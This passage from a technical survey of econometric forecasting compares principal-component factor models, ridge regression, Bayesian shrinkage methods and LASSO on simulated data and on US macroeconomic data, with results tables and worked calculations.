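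Carrasco and Rossi (2016), in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models*, recommend generalised cross-validation, which minimises s²(k)/(1 − k/T)². It inflates the in-sample error to allow for the number of coefficients and, despite its name, does not hold back any data. With 262 observations and a few components, its threshold is almost the same as AIC's. They show that it does better than Bai and Ng's criteria when the predictors have no factor structure, or when the factors that explain most of the predictors' variance are not the ones that matter most for the target.

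Ordinary cross-validation fits the model partly on data from after the dates it forecasts. A version that respects time order works as follows:

1. Set aside the latest part of the available sample, such as the last ten years.
2. At each date in it, compute the components and the regression from the data known at that date, and make a forecast with each k up to a maximum.
3. Compare the average squared errors and use the k with the smallest.

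Repeating this at every new forecast date amounts to choosing k by its past forecast errors. This addresses the forecaster's question most directly because it accounts for errors in the components as well as the coefficients. But the record of past errors is usually short, and overlapping forecasts further reduce the information in it. At a twelve-month horizon, the latest usable error comes from a forecast made a year ago, so the method is slow to switch when a different k starts to work better.

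*Dynamic factor and double PCA models for partially observed survival curves* forecasts demand for short-term rentals in the form of survival curves. Because small differences in forecast accuracy may be due to chance, it adds a test after cross-validation on held-out data. The test resamples the differences in accuracy between forecasts with n and n + 1 components to see whether the extra component makes a systematic difference.

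A forecaster can also fix a small number of components in advance. This avoids selection errors and the jumps in the forecast that occur when the selected k changes. But the right number is hard to know beforehand, as with the fixed numbers in Stock and Watson's tests.

### The costs of too few and too many

Stock and Watson included five selection rules in their 2002 simulations. As before, the score is 1 when a forecast matches the one made with the true factors, and always forecasting the target's mean would score 0. AIC and BIC in the table refer to the forecasting regression.

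| Case | True number used | ICp1 | ICp2 | ICp3 | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 factors, N = 100, T = 100, up to 10 allowed | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 10 factors, N = 250, T = 100, up to 10 allowed | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 factors, N = 333 with a quarter irrelevant, T = 100, up to 10 allowed | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 5 factors, N = 50, T = 25, up to 5 allowed | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
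| 2 factors, N = 50, T = 25, up to 10 allowed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 factors with drifting loadings and other complications, N = 250, T = 100, up to 15 allowed | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

With ten factors and 100 series, ICp2 selected so few components that its forecasts were little better than the mean. Stock and Watson attributed this to the size of the penalty, and a rough calculation supports them. The ten factors explained 45% of the variance of a typical predictor, which lowers ln V(k) by about 0.60 if the series are standardised. The penalty for ten components is 0.92 under ICp2, 0.78 under ICp1 and only 0.46 under ICp3. Raising N to 250 reduces the first two penalties to about 0.65 and 0.60, and the performance of both criteria recovers. Adding 83 irrelevant series reduces the factors' share of the variance, and both criteria perform badly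 again, even though the number of useful series is unchanged.

ICp3 makes the opposite error, choosing too many components, when there are two factors, 25 periods and up to ten components allowed. In a pure-noise dataset of this size, the largest component lowers ln V(k) by about 0.12. The penalty is 0.13 under ICp3, against 0.17 under ICp1 and 0.19 under ICp2, so noise can easily lead ICp3 to include extra components. By the formula for the error from estimating coefficients, using ten predictors with 25 observations adds 71% of the noise variance to the expected squared error, compared with 9% for two predictors. Doubling T to 50 raised ICp3's score from 0.28 to 0.70. A lower maximum also protects against this error. When Stock and Watson allowed only two components with 25 periods, ICp3 scored 0.90.

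In longer samples, using too few components usually increases forecast error more than using too many. In the simplest simulations, each factor and the target's noise had variance 1, and each factor had a coefficient of 1 in the equation for the target. Leaving out a factor therefore added 1 to the expected squared error, while including a useless component added only about 0.01 when T was 100. With five true factors, 100 series and 100 periods, forecasts that used AIC to choose up to fifteen components still scored 0.89, compared with 0.93 for forecasts that used the true number.

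The simulations exaggerate this asymmetry, because ten factors of that size make the target far more predictable than most economic series. They also give every factor the same coefficient, which favours the ICp criteria because the number of factors then equals the number of useful components. Still, AIC and BIC avoided the worst failures, and in the hardest case they gave slightly better forecasts than using the true number of factors. The ICp criteria probably selected too many factors in that case because of drifting loadings and persistent noise, since all three scored about the same.

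### Which rule forecasts best

The choice of rule has sometimes mattered much less on real data. In Stock and Watson's industrial production test, which allowed up to ten components, all five rules gave similar results.

Researchers have published few direct comparisons since then, and practice still varies. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) uses ICp1 with a maximum of fifteen factors to forecast 14 FRED-MD series one month ahead, and describes a high maximum as a common convention. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) tries two, four and eight factors on 105 FRED-QD series, on the grounds that theory gives no clear guidance. It judges them by their forecasts for 1992 to 2023.

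More recent evidence suggests that knowing the true number of factors is not enough to forecast well. Carrasco and Rossi used simulations to compare traditional factor forecasts with several methods, including principal components, tuned by generalised cross-validation. The tuned methods had the largest advantage when many factors mattered or when the factors were unrelated to the target. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, found that principal component forecasts deteriorated in small samples when the loadings were weak and the noise was correlated over time. Part of the reason was that the best number of components for forecasting could exceed the true number of factors. When a factor is hard to estimate, some of its signal can end up in later components, and a forecaster who uses only as many components as there are factors loses that signal.

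Bai and Ng's criteria therefore give a reasonable first choice of k for a forecast, but a few larger and smaller values are worth checking against past forecast errors. This has little downside as long as the maximum k stays small relative to T. Boot and Keijsers also tested ridge regression. A principal component forecast gives each component either full weight or none, whereas ridge reduces the weights gradually and shrinks the components that explain the least variance most heavily.

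## 2005 to 2012: principal components tested against shrinkage

Ridge regression and principal component regression both start from the same least-squares coefficients on the principal components but multiply them by different weights. Between 2005 and 2012, researchers tested whether giving partial weight to many components forecasts better than giving full weight to a few.

### Ridge as a set of weights on the components

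Suppose a forecaster regresses the target on all the components at once. The components are uncorrelated with one another, so each gets the same coefficient it would have on its own. For component i, least squares divides its covariance with the target by its variance, which is the eigenvalue dᵢ. Ridge regression on the original predictors amounts to the same calculation, except that it adds a penalty to the variance before dividing. It therefore multiplies each least-squares coefficient by

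dᵢ/(dᵢ + penalty),

where the penalty is λ divided by the number of observations. Principal component regression multiplies the first k coefficients by 1 and the rest by 0.

In the example with one factor behind 100 predictors, the leading eigenvalue is 50.5 and the other 99 are each 0.5. A penalty of 5 keeps 91% (50.5/55.5) of the leading coefficient and 9% (0.5/5.5) of each of the others.

With 200 observations, this compromise adds little error. Shrinking the leading coefficient by 9% adds about 0.8% of the noise variance to the expected squared error, and estimating the shrunken coefficients adds another 0.8%. The total is about 1.03 times the noise variance, compared with 1.015 for a regression on the average of the predictors and 2.03 for least squares on all of them. Like the earlier figures for the average, this calculation treats the components' weights as known.

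Like principal component regression, ridge can fail when the target depends on a component with a small eigenvalue. In the earlier example where only four of 100 predictors were useful, their component had an eigenvalue of 2.5, so a penalty of 5 would shrink its coefficient by two-thirds.

Ridge also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the forecaster believes, before seeing the data, that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The ridge estimates are then the most probable coefficients given the data, and λ equals the noise variance divided by the variance of that distribution, so the penalty is larger when the forecaster expects smaller coefficients. LASSO corresponds to a distribution with a sharp peak at zero.

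### Nearly the same forecasts from ridge and components

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, compared the two methods on 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. They forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation twelve months ahead, estimating each model on the latest ten years of data. They chose ridge penalties that left a given share of the target's variance unexplained in 1959–1969, then kept them fixed. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a naive forecast that projects the average past change.

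| Forecast | Production, 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 | Inflation, 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 components | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 10 components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.71 |
| 50 components | 0.93 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 2.47 |
| Ridge, 10% unexplained | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| Ridge, 50% unexplained | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
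| Ridge, 80% unexplained | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Over the whole period, ridge regression with a moderate penalty did about as well as a few components, and the forecasts were similar. When the penalty left half the variance unexplained, the ridge forecasts had a correlation with those from ten components of 0.93 for production and 0.92 for inflation. When it left 90% unexplained, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.33, and the ridge forecasts were much less accurate. Ridge therefore forecast best when it used nearly the same information as the components.

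The ridge forecasts varied much less, however. For production, their variance was 0.39 times that of the target, compared with 0.97 for the forecasts from ten components. This probably explains why ridge's performance worsened less after 1985, when large predicted movements often did not happen. But like the component forecasts, ridge lost its advantage over the naive forecast, so gradual shrinkage did not solve the problem that D'Agostino and colleagues found in component forecasts.

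De Mol and colleagues attribute the similarity to strong correlation among the predictors. When a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a suitable penalty barely shrinks the coefficients on the leading components and shrinks the others nearly to zero. The components were less clearly separated in their data than in the example above. For production, the penalty that left half the variance unexplained was about 2.7 per observation, which would keep 83% of the coefficient on a component that explained 10% of the predictors' variance and 33% on one that explained 1%.

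The right penalty also depends on N. If the example had 1,000 predictors instead of 100, the leading eigenvalue would be 500.5 and the others would still be 0.5. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would again keep 91% of the leading coefficient, but only 1% of each of the others. The paper proves more generally that if the factors are pervasive and the noise is less so, ridge forecasts approach the best possible forecast as N and T grow, regardless of which grows faster. This requires λ to rise in proportion to N, and to rise faster than √T but more slowly than T.

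In the test, the penalties that worked well ranged from half to ten times N. Such a wide range is encouraging for a forecaster who has to guess the penalty, but a single data set cannot confirm how the penalty should change with N. LASSO on the original predictors forecast about as well as the other two methods.

### Shrinking by the t-statistic

Ridge gives two components with the same eigenvalue the same weight, even if only one of them helps forecast the target. Many other methods instead look at how strongly each component is related to the target. Stock and Watson (2004), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, a working paper that they revised in 2005, showed that several of these methods share one form. Scale each component Pᵢ to have variance 1, and let δ̂ᵢ be its least-squares coefficient. Its t-statistic is tᵢ = √T δ̂ᵢ/s, where s is the estimated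 standard deviation of the regression error. In large samples, the forecast is then approximately

Σᵢ ψ(tᵢ) δ̂ᵢ Pᵢ.

Each method has its own function ψ, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Pretesting keeps a coefficient if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold c in absolute value, so

ψ(t) = 1 if |t| > c, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing components by AIC is roughly equivalent to pretesting with a threshold of c = √2, or about 1.4. For BIC, the threshold is √(ln T), which is about 2.4 with 30 years of monthly data.

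Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, softens this rule. It generates many artificial samples that resemble the original, pretests the coefficients in each one and averages the results. A coefficient near the threshold survives in some samples and not in others, so the average gives it partial weight. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function and φ for its density, the function is

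ψ(t) = 1 − Φ(t + c) + Φ(t − c) + [φ(t − c) − φ(t + c)]/t.

If a coefficient of 0.30 has a t-statistic of 1.5 and the threshold is 1.96, pretesting sets the coefficient to zero. The bagging formula gives 1 − 0.9997 + 0.3228 + (0.3589 − 0.0010)/1.5 = 0.56, so bagging reduces the coefficient to 0.17. If the t-statistic were 2.5, pretesting would keep the full 0.30 and bagging would reduce it to 0.25.

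Bayesian model averaging starts from a probability q that a coefficient is non-zero and averages the forecasts from all possible sets of components. Its ψ is the updated probability that the coefficient is non-zero, given its t-statistic, multiplied by 1/(1 + g). The number g sets how much the method shrinks a coefficient, given that it is non-zero. Empirical Bayes methods estimate settings such as q and g from the data instead of fixing them in advance.

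The table applies these formulas to several t-statistics. The last column uses q = 0.03 and g = 0.03, the values that Stock and Watson estimated for the US unemployment rate six months ahead.

| t-statistic | Pretest, c = 1.96 | Bagging, c = 1.96 | Bagging, c = 2.58 | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
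| 2.5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The usual derivations of the Bayesian methods assume independent, normally distributed errors, but forecasts several months ahead violate this assumption. Stock and Watson proved that the common form holds under much weaker conditions, even if the number of components grows in proportion to T. The result describes how each method treats a coefficient but doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

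The working paper tested the methods on nine monthly US series at horizons of up to a year, with forecasts from 1974 to 2003. Autoregressions with a few components were the most accurate, and bagging did poorly. The component forecasts had a mean squared error 0.96 times that of an average of single-predictor forecasts. The ratio was 1.54 for bagging with a threshold of 1.96 because, as the table shows, bagging with this threshold keeps at least 28% of every coefficient, so the estimation errors from many useless components add up. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with those from least squares on all the predictors. Raising the threshold to 2.58 lowered the ratio to 1.28.

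The empirical Bayes estimates supported using few components for some of the series. For unemployment and consumer prices, they gave nearly full weight to the first few components and very little to the rest. For the Treasury bond rate, they spread substantial weight over all the components.

### A test on 143 series

The published version, *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2012), reports a broader test on 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008. Stock and Watson computed the components from 109 of these series, leaving out totals such as GDP whose parts were already in the data. They forecast all 143 series one, two and four quarters ahead.

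The benchmark used only the first five components, at full weight. The shrinkage methods could use 50, so they would do better if the later ones contained useful information. All the forecasts also allowed for four lags of the target. At each date from 1985 on, Stock and Watson used the latest 100 quarters to estimate the coefficients and to choose the settings of each shrinkage function by cross-validation. In the cross-validation, they left out several quarters on either side of each date they predicted, to keep overlapping outcomes from distorting the choice of settings.

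The table gives the median, across the 143 series, of each method's root mean squared error divided by that of the five-component forecast. A ratio of 1.02 means a mean squared error about 4% higher. The logit method uses a flexible S-shaped function of the t-statistic.

| Forecast | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five components | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
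| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.011 | 1.016 |
| Logit | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 |
| Pretest | 1.048 | 1.030 | 1.048 |
| Least squares on 50 components | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 |
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.990 | 0.980 |

Every shrinkage method had a median above 1 at every horizon, although the best ones were close to 1. The five components were not a strong benchmark in this period. They beat the autoregression for 85 of the 143 series one quarter ahead, but for only 59 at two quarters and 53 at four. For the series on which a shrinkage method beat the autoregression, its median error was still usually about the same as the five components' error.

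The results varied by type of series. The next table compares the autoregression with Bayesian model averaging, the shrinkage method that did best overall. The figures are again median ratios to the five-component forecast, and horizons are in quarters.

| Series (number) | Autoregression, 1 | 2 | 4 | Model averaging, 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP components (16) | 1.029 | 1.009 | 0.981 | 1.032 | 1.015 | 1.033 |
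| Industrial production (14) | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 1.031 | 1.038 | 1.008 |
| Employment (20) | 1.022 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 1.033 | 1.011 | 1.022 |
| Unemployment (7) | 1.138 | 1.235 | 1.218 | 0.995 | 1.021 | 1.056 |
| Housing (6) | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
| Inventories and orders (6) | 1.020 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 0.973 | 1.021 |
| Prices (37) | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 1.010 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
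| Wages (6) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.975 | 1.008 | 0.996 | 1.008 |
| Interest rates (13) | 1.006 | 0.971 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.015 | 1.023 |
| Money and credit (7) | 1.008 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 1.001 | 0.998 |
| Exchange rates (5) | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.018 |
| Share prices (5) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.967 | 1.001 | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| Consumer expectations (1) | 0.960 | 0.976 | 1.001 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 1.086 |

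For output and employment, the five components did better than model averaging at all three horizons. Stock and Watson conclude that a few components make efficient use of the data for these series. But at four quarters the autoregression was more accurate than the components for GDP, industrial production and employment, so the evidence for components comes mainly from one-quarter forecasts. The exception is unemployment, where the autoregression's error was at least 14% higher than the components' at every horizon.

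For inflation, exchange rates and share prices, no method improved much on the autoregression. For share prices four quarters ahead, shrinkage achieved a ratio of 0.958, compared with 0.967 for the autoregression. Because the components held little information about the S&P 500 share index, most methods gave most of them weights of only 0.1 to 0.2. Even so, all four methods did slightly worse than the five-component forecast one quarter ahead.

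Results for a small group of series gave some support to shrinkage. Model averaging reduced the error for inventories and orders by 8% one quarter ahead, but the gain disappeared at four quarters. Cross-validation on the full sample showed gains of 7% to 8% for real wages in goods-producing industries two quarters ahead, but the simulated forecasts from 1985 onwards did not confirm them.

Relaxing the five-component restriction with shrinkage methods changed the forecasts considerably but seldom improved them. Model averaging put at least 90% of its squared weights on the first five components for 26% of the series that received noticeable weights. For another quarter of these series, it put only about 5% there, the same share as equal weights on 100 components would give.

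A likely reason is that the t-statistics are noisy. Among 50 useless components, two or three would have t-statistics above 1.96 in absolute value by chance. A fixed rule that keeps the first five components avoids this error, although it leaves out any useful later ones.

The test may make the shrinkage methods look somewhat worse than they are, because estimating their settings from 100 quarters adds error. In cross-validation on all the data, their median ratios were slightly below 1, but that calculation leaves out the error from choosing the settings. Stock and Watson suggest that the true ratio lies between the two results, very close to 1. Using five components is simpler, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that adding the rest would improve accuracy.

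This conclusion applies to shrinking the components, not the original predictors. Stock and Watson chose components partly because the original series are strongly correlated, which makes their coefficients and any selection among them unstable. The choice matters little for ridge, because ridge on the original predictors already shrinks the components according to their eigenvalues. It matters much more for pretesting and LASSO, because a single useful predictor may be spread over dozens of components, none of which has a large t-statistic.

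### Adding partial least squares to the comparison

Carrasco and Rossi extended the eigenvalue view to two other methods. Landweber–Fridman regression starts with small coefficients and moves them towards least squares in a series of steps, stopping early. After m steps of size a, it multiplies the coefficient on component i by

1 − (1 − a dᵢ)ᵐ.

The step size must be less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example with one factor and 100 predictors, two steps of size 0.018 keep 99% of the leading coefficient and 2% of each of the others. This separates the factor from the noise more sharply than the ridge penalty of 5 does.

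Partial least squares uses the target to build combinations of the predictors. The first combination weights each predictor by its covariance with the target, and later ones refine the fit. The result is still a weighted sum over the principal components, but the weights depend on the target and can be negative or greater than 1. If only the fifth component matters, one partial least squares combination can capture it in theory, while principal component regression needs all five. However, the weights have to be estimated from the target's noisy history.

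With a fixed number of pervasive factors, components have a better large-sample guarantee than ridge. When N is large, the gap between the component forecast and the best possible forecast shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, and Landweber–Fridman achieves the same rate. For ridge, the guaranteed rate is only 1/T^¼. At these rates, quadrupling T would halve the gap for components but reduce it by only 29% for ridge. Ridge has the slower rate because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the factors. If the eigenvalues decline gradually and the signal is hard to recover, all three methods have the same rate.

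In the simulations, tuning often mattered more than the choice of method. With 50 factors, 200 predictors and 500 periods, Bai and Ng's criterion selected the maximum of 200 components. Generalised cross-validation selected about 51, which roughly halved the forecast error. Ridge tuned by generalised cross-validation and partial least squares tuned by ordinary cross-validation gave similar gains.

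Landweber–Fridman came out ahead in most of the simulations, but some of its reported gains look too large. With four factors, the mean squared error of the component forecast should be at most about 4% above the unavoidable noise, yet the reported error for Landweber–Fridman was 8% lower than that of the components, which would put it below the noise.

The application to US data is more informative. Carrasco and Rossi forecast GDP growth and inflation from 31 quarterly predictors, estimating the models on the latest 40 quarters. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to an autoregression.

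| Method | Growth, 1 quarter | Growth, 4 quarters | Inflation, 1 quarter | Inflation, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, Bai and Ng's criterion | 1.15 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Components, generalised cross-validation | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Ridge | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Landweber–Fridman | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Partial least squares | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

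Ridge gave the best growth forecasts at both horizons, and its 16% gain four quarters ahead was the only improvement in the table significant at the 5% level. None of the methods clearly improved the inflation forecasts. Partial least squares had the largest error for inflation at both horizons, which suggests that 40 quarters were too few to identify which predictors mattered.

The advantage of ridge over components depended on the setup. When Carrasco and Rossi added two more lags of each predictor, the components tuned by generalised cross-validation improved to a ratio of 0.83 for growth four quarters ahead, while ridge stayed at 0.84. With Mallows' criterion, another rule for choosing the penalty or the number of components, the ratio was 0.76 for ridge and 0.91 for components. An equally weighted average of the component, ridge and Landweber–Fridman forecasts was less sensitive to these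 choices. Its ratio for growth four quarters ahead was between 0.74 and 0.81 with either tuning rule, with or without the extra lags.

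## 2008 to 2026: principal components against LASSO selection

De Mol and colleagues tested LASSO, which keeps some predictors and drops the rest, in 2008 and found that it forecast about as well as principal components. Later comparisons have had mixed results on which is better, partly because they forecast different variables and count wins differently.

### How LASSO chooses

LASSO's rule is simplest when the predictors are uncorrelated with one another and each has variance 1. If b is a predictor's least-squares coefficient, its LASSO coefficient is

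β = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ/(2T), 0).

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With 200 observations and λ = 40, the threshold is 0.1, so a coefficient of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and one of 0.08 becomes zero. Pretesting would leave the large coefficient at 0.30, and ridge would shrink both by the same percentage. A variant, the adaptive LASSO, penalises a predictor less if its coefficient in a preliminary regression was large.

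When predictors are correlated, the formula no longer holds, but an appendix to Pesaran and Smith's paper gives a similar condition. At the solution, all the selected predictors have the same absolute covariance with the forecast errors, and no dropped predictor has a larger one. LASSO therefore selects a predictor only if it helps explain what the others leave unexplained.

The penalty λ determines how many predictors LASSO keeps. Smeekes and Wijler (2016), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Penalized Regression Methods*, compared setting it by BIC, which penalizes each non-zero coefficient, with setting it by validation in time order, holding out the last third of the sample. In simulations with 100 observations and 50 uncorrelated predictors, of which five mattered, LASSO kept an average of 8.3 predictors with BIC and 15.3 with time-ordered validation. The forecasts were almost equally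 accurate, with mean squared errors 1.19 and 1.20 times that of least squares on the five useful predictors. On US data, BIC gave LASSO its best result in 73% of cases.

Pesaran and Smith instead split the sample into ten consecutive blocks. They found the best λ for each block and averaged the ten values, because pooling the errors would have let the most volatile blocks dominate.

### Near-duplicates

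Suppose two predictors are almost identical, such as two measures of employment, and the best total coefficient on them is 0.4. LASSO's penalty is 0.4λ whether one predictor gets the whole coefficient or they share it. Its selection therefore depends on tiny differences in fit, and a few more months of data can replace one predictor with the other. Ridge's penalty is 0.16λ if one predictor gets the whole coefficient and 0.08λ if they share it equally, so ridge splits the coefficient.

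More data do not always solve this. Suppose two predictors matter, with coefficients of the same sign, and have a correlation of ρ with each other. A useless third has correlations of r₁ and r₂ with them. Pesaran and Smith show that LASSO can reliably exclude the third only if

|r₁ + r₂| < 1 + ρ.

If the useful predictors are uncorrelated with each other and the useless one has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, the left side of the condition is 1.2, so the condition fails. LASSO may then keep selecting the useless predictor no matter how long the sample is.

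This matters more for interpretation than for forecasting. The useless predictor in this example has a correlation of 0.85 with the sum of the useful ones, so it is a good substitute for them. In Smeekes and Wijler's simulations with 50 predictors, LASSO tuned by BIC selected exactly the right five in 12% of samples when the predictors were uncorrelated. When they raised the correlation between neighbouring predictors to 0.6, this fell to 5%, but the relative forecast error hardly changed, going from 1.19 to 1.16. LASSO included all five useful predictors every time but usually added irrelevant ones.

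### When the target follows the factor, and when it does not

In the example where one factor drives both the target and 100 predictors, an average of five predictors captures 5/6 of the factor's variance, compared with half for a single predictor and about 99% for the average of all 100. Any method that keeps only a few predictors loses some of this signal, and one that keeps many has to estimate more coefficients. For least squares on m predictors fixed in advance, with 200 observations, the expected squared error is

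[1 + 1/(m + 1)] × [1 + m/(199 − m)].

The best m is about 12, which gives 1.15, compared with 1.015 for the principal component. LASSO also shrinks its coefficients, so it could do somewhat better than 1.15, but it would have to use most of the predictors to match the component.

Now suppose the target instead depends on the noise specific to one predictor, such as movements in building permits that the business cycle doesn't explain. The first component averages that noise away. LASSO can find the predictor easily because its correlation with the target is 0.5, while the other 99 predictors' chance correlations with the target would rarely exceed 0.25 with 200 observations.

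The table gives expected squared errors in both cases. In the last column, every set of predictors includes the one that matters.

| Forecast based on | Target follows the factor | Target follows one predictor's noise |
|---|---|---|
| The component | 1.02 | 2.01 |
| One predictor | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Five predictors | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Twelve predictors | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| The component and one predictor | 1.02 | 1.02 |
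| All 100 predictors | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Even the right predictor gives an error of 1.51 on its own, because half of its variance comes from the factor, which is irrelevant to this target. To remove the factor, LASSO would have to estimate it with small negative coefficients on many other predictors, which its penalty discourages. Adding the principal component as a predictor removes the factor with one coefficient.

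### Simulations with and without factors

Smeekes and Wijler's simulations confirm that principal components forecast poorly when the predictors share no common factor. With 50 independent predictors, five of them useful, the principal component forecast had a mean squared error 9.5 times that of least squares using only those five. This was only slightly better than forecasting the mean.

They also simulated 50 predictors driven by one or four factors, with a target that depended only on the factors. The table gives mean squared errors relative to those of a forecast using the true number of components. "Looser criterion" is another of Bai and Ng's criteria, which picked more components here than ICp1 did.

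| Simulated data | Components, ICp1 | Components, looser criterion | LASSO | Ridge | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| One factor, 40% of loadings zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.81 |
| Four factors | 1.19 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.74 |
| Four factors, 40% of loadings zero | 2.06 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| One factor, 40% zero, correlated noise | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
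| Four factors, 40% zero, correlated noise | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

In the first four rows, components beat LASSO if the criterion selects enough of them. In the fourth row, ICp1 selected 3.3 factors on average instead of four, and this small shortfall hurt the forecasts far more than the choice between components and LASSO. LASSO was never the best method in these rows, but never did worse than 1.25. A few predictors that respond to the factors can replace them reasonably well.

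Smeekes and Wijler conclude from the last two rows that LASSO is more robust than components when the noise terms are strongly correlated. This is plausible, since with one factor the component recovered only 41% of the factor's variation under this correlation, down from 94%. But the reported gain is too large for the design they describe. With one factor, the target has a variance of 2, half of which is unforecastable, so forecasting the mean would give an error of about 2 and no method could get below 1. A ratio of 0.28 is therefore impossible unless the component forecast was far worse than forecasting the mean.

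LASSO may have another advantage with trending series because it can be applied to their levels. Forecasters normally convert such series to changes before computing principal components, which discards any long-run link between the levels. Smeekes and Wijler simulated a target with a long-run link to three trending series among 50 candidates. When the target closed any gap with those three series within one period, the adaptive LASSO had a mean squared error of 4.7 on the levels and 8.9 on data differenced according to a standard test for trends. When the target closed only a tenth of the gap each period, the error was 16.3 on the levels and 2.1 on the differenced data. Using levels is therefore risky unless the target closes the gap quickly.

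### Eight US series, 1959 to 2015

Smeekes and Wijler then forecast eight monthly US series from the 133 series in FRED-MD. The table gives mean squared errors relative to those of an autoregression, with expanding windows. Each figure uses whichever tuning rule turned out best, so both methods look better than they would have in practice.

| Target | Components, 1 month | LASSO, 1 month | Components, 12 months | LASSO, 12 months |
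|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Industrial production | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Employment | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Producer prices | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Consumer prices | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Consumer prices without food | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

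In forecasts twelve months ahead, components did better than LASSO for all four measures of real activity, and LASSO did at least as well for all four price series. The gaps were wider in both groups with twelve-year rolling windows. For employment, the ratio was then 0.73 for components and 0.98 for LASSO. This pattern would make sense if real activity follows the business cycle, which moves most predictors, while inflation depends more on a few series. However, the forecasts start in the early 1970s, and components lost much of their advantage over autoregressions after 1985, so these ratios may overstate the gains a forecaster could expect now.

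Smeekes and Wijler instead emphasise how often each type of method forecast best. Across eight targets, three horizons and two types of window, a shrinkage method was best in 25 of 48 cases, a hybrid of LASSO and components in 13, a component method in nine and the autoregression in one. The shrinkage group includes ridge, so its 25 wins may not all be for LASSO. It also contains five of the 14 methods, so it would have won about 17 cases if every method had an equal chance. Winning 25 is still a good result, but less striking than it first appears.

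### Conflicting counts from 11 US series

Kim and Swanson (2016), in *Mining Big Data Using Parsimonious Factor, Machine Learning, Variable Selection and Shrinkage*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They forecast 11 US series, including unemployment, consumer prices and the S&P 500, from 144 monthly series that ended in May 2009. They tested standard components, sparse components that give many predictors a weight of zero, and independent components that must be statistically independent and not just uncorrelated. They combined these with ridge, bagging and several relatives of LASSO, and also tried the shrinkage methods alone.

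Models that used components were best for ten of the 11 targets one month ahead, and for nine at both three and twelve months. Shrinkage methods alone were almost never best. But 24 of the 28 specifications used components, so if every specification had been equally likely to be best, component models would have been best for nine or ten targets. The counts therefore give little evidence that components are better than LASSO.

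The comparison among kinds of component is more balanced. The best forecast used standard principal components for only two targets one month ahead, but for eight at three months and seven at twelve. Kim and Swanson suggest that an average over all the predictors may be more robust to changes in the economy, which reduce accuracy more at long horizons.

### LASSO in large vector autoregressions

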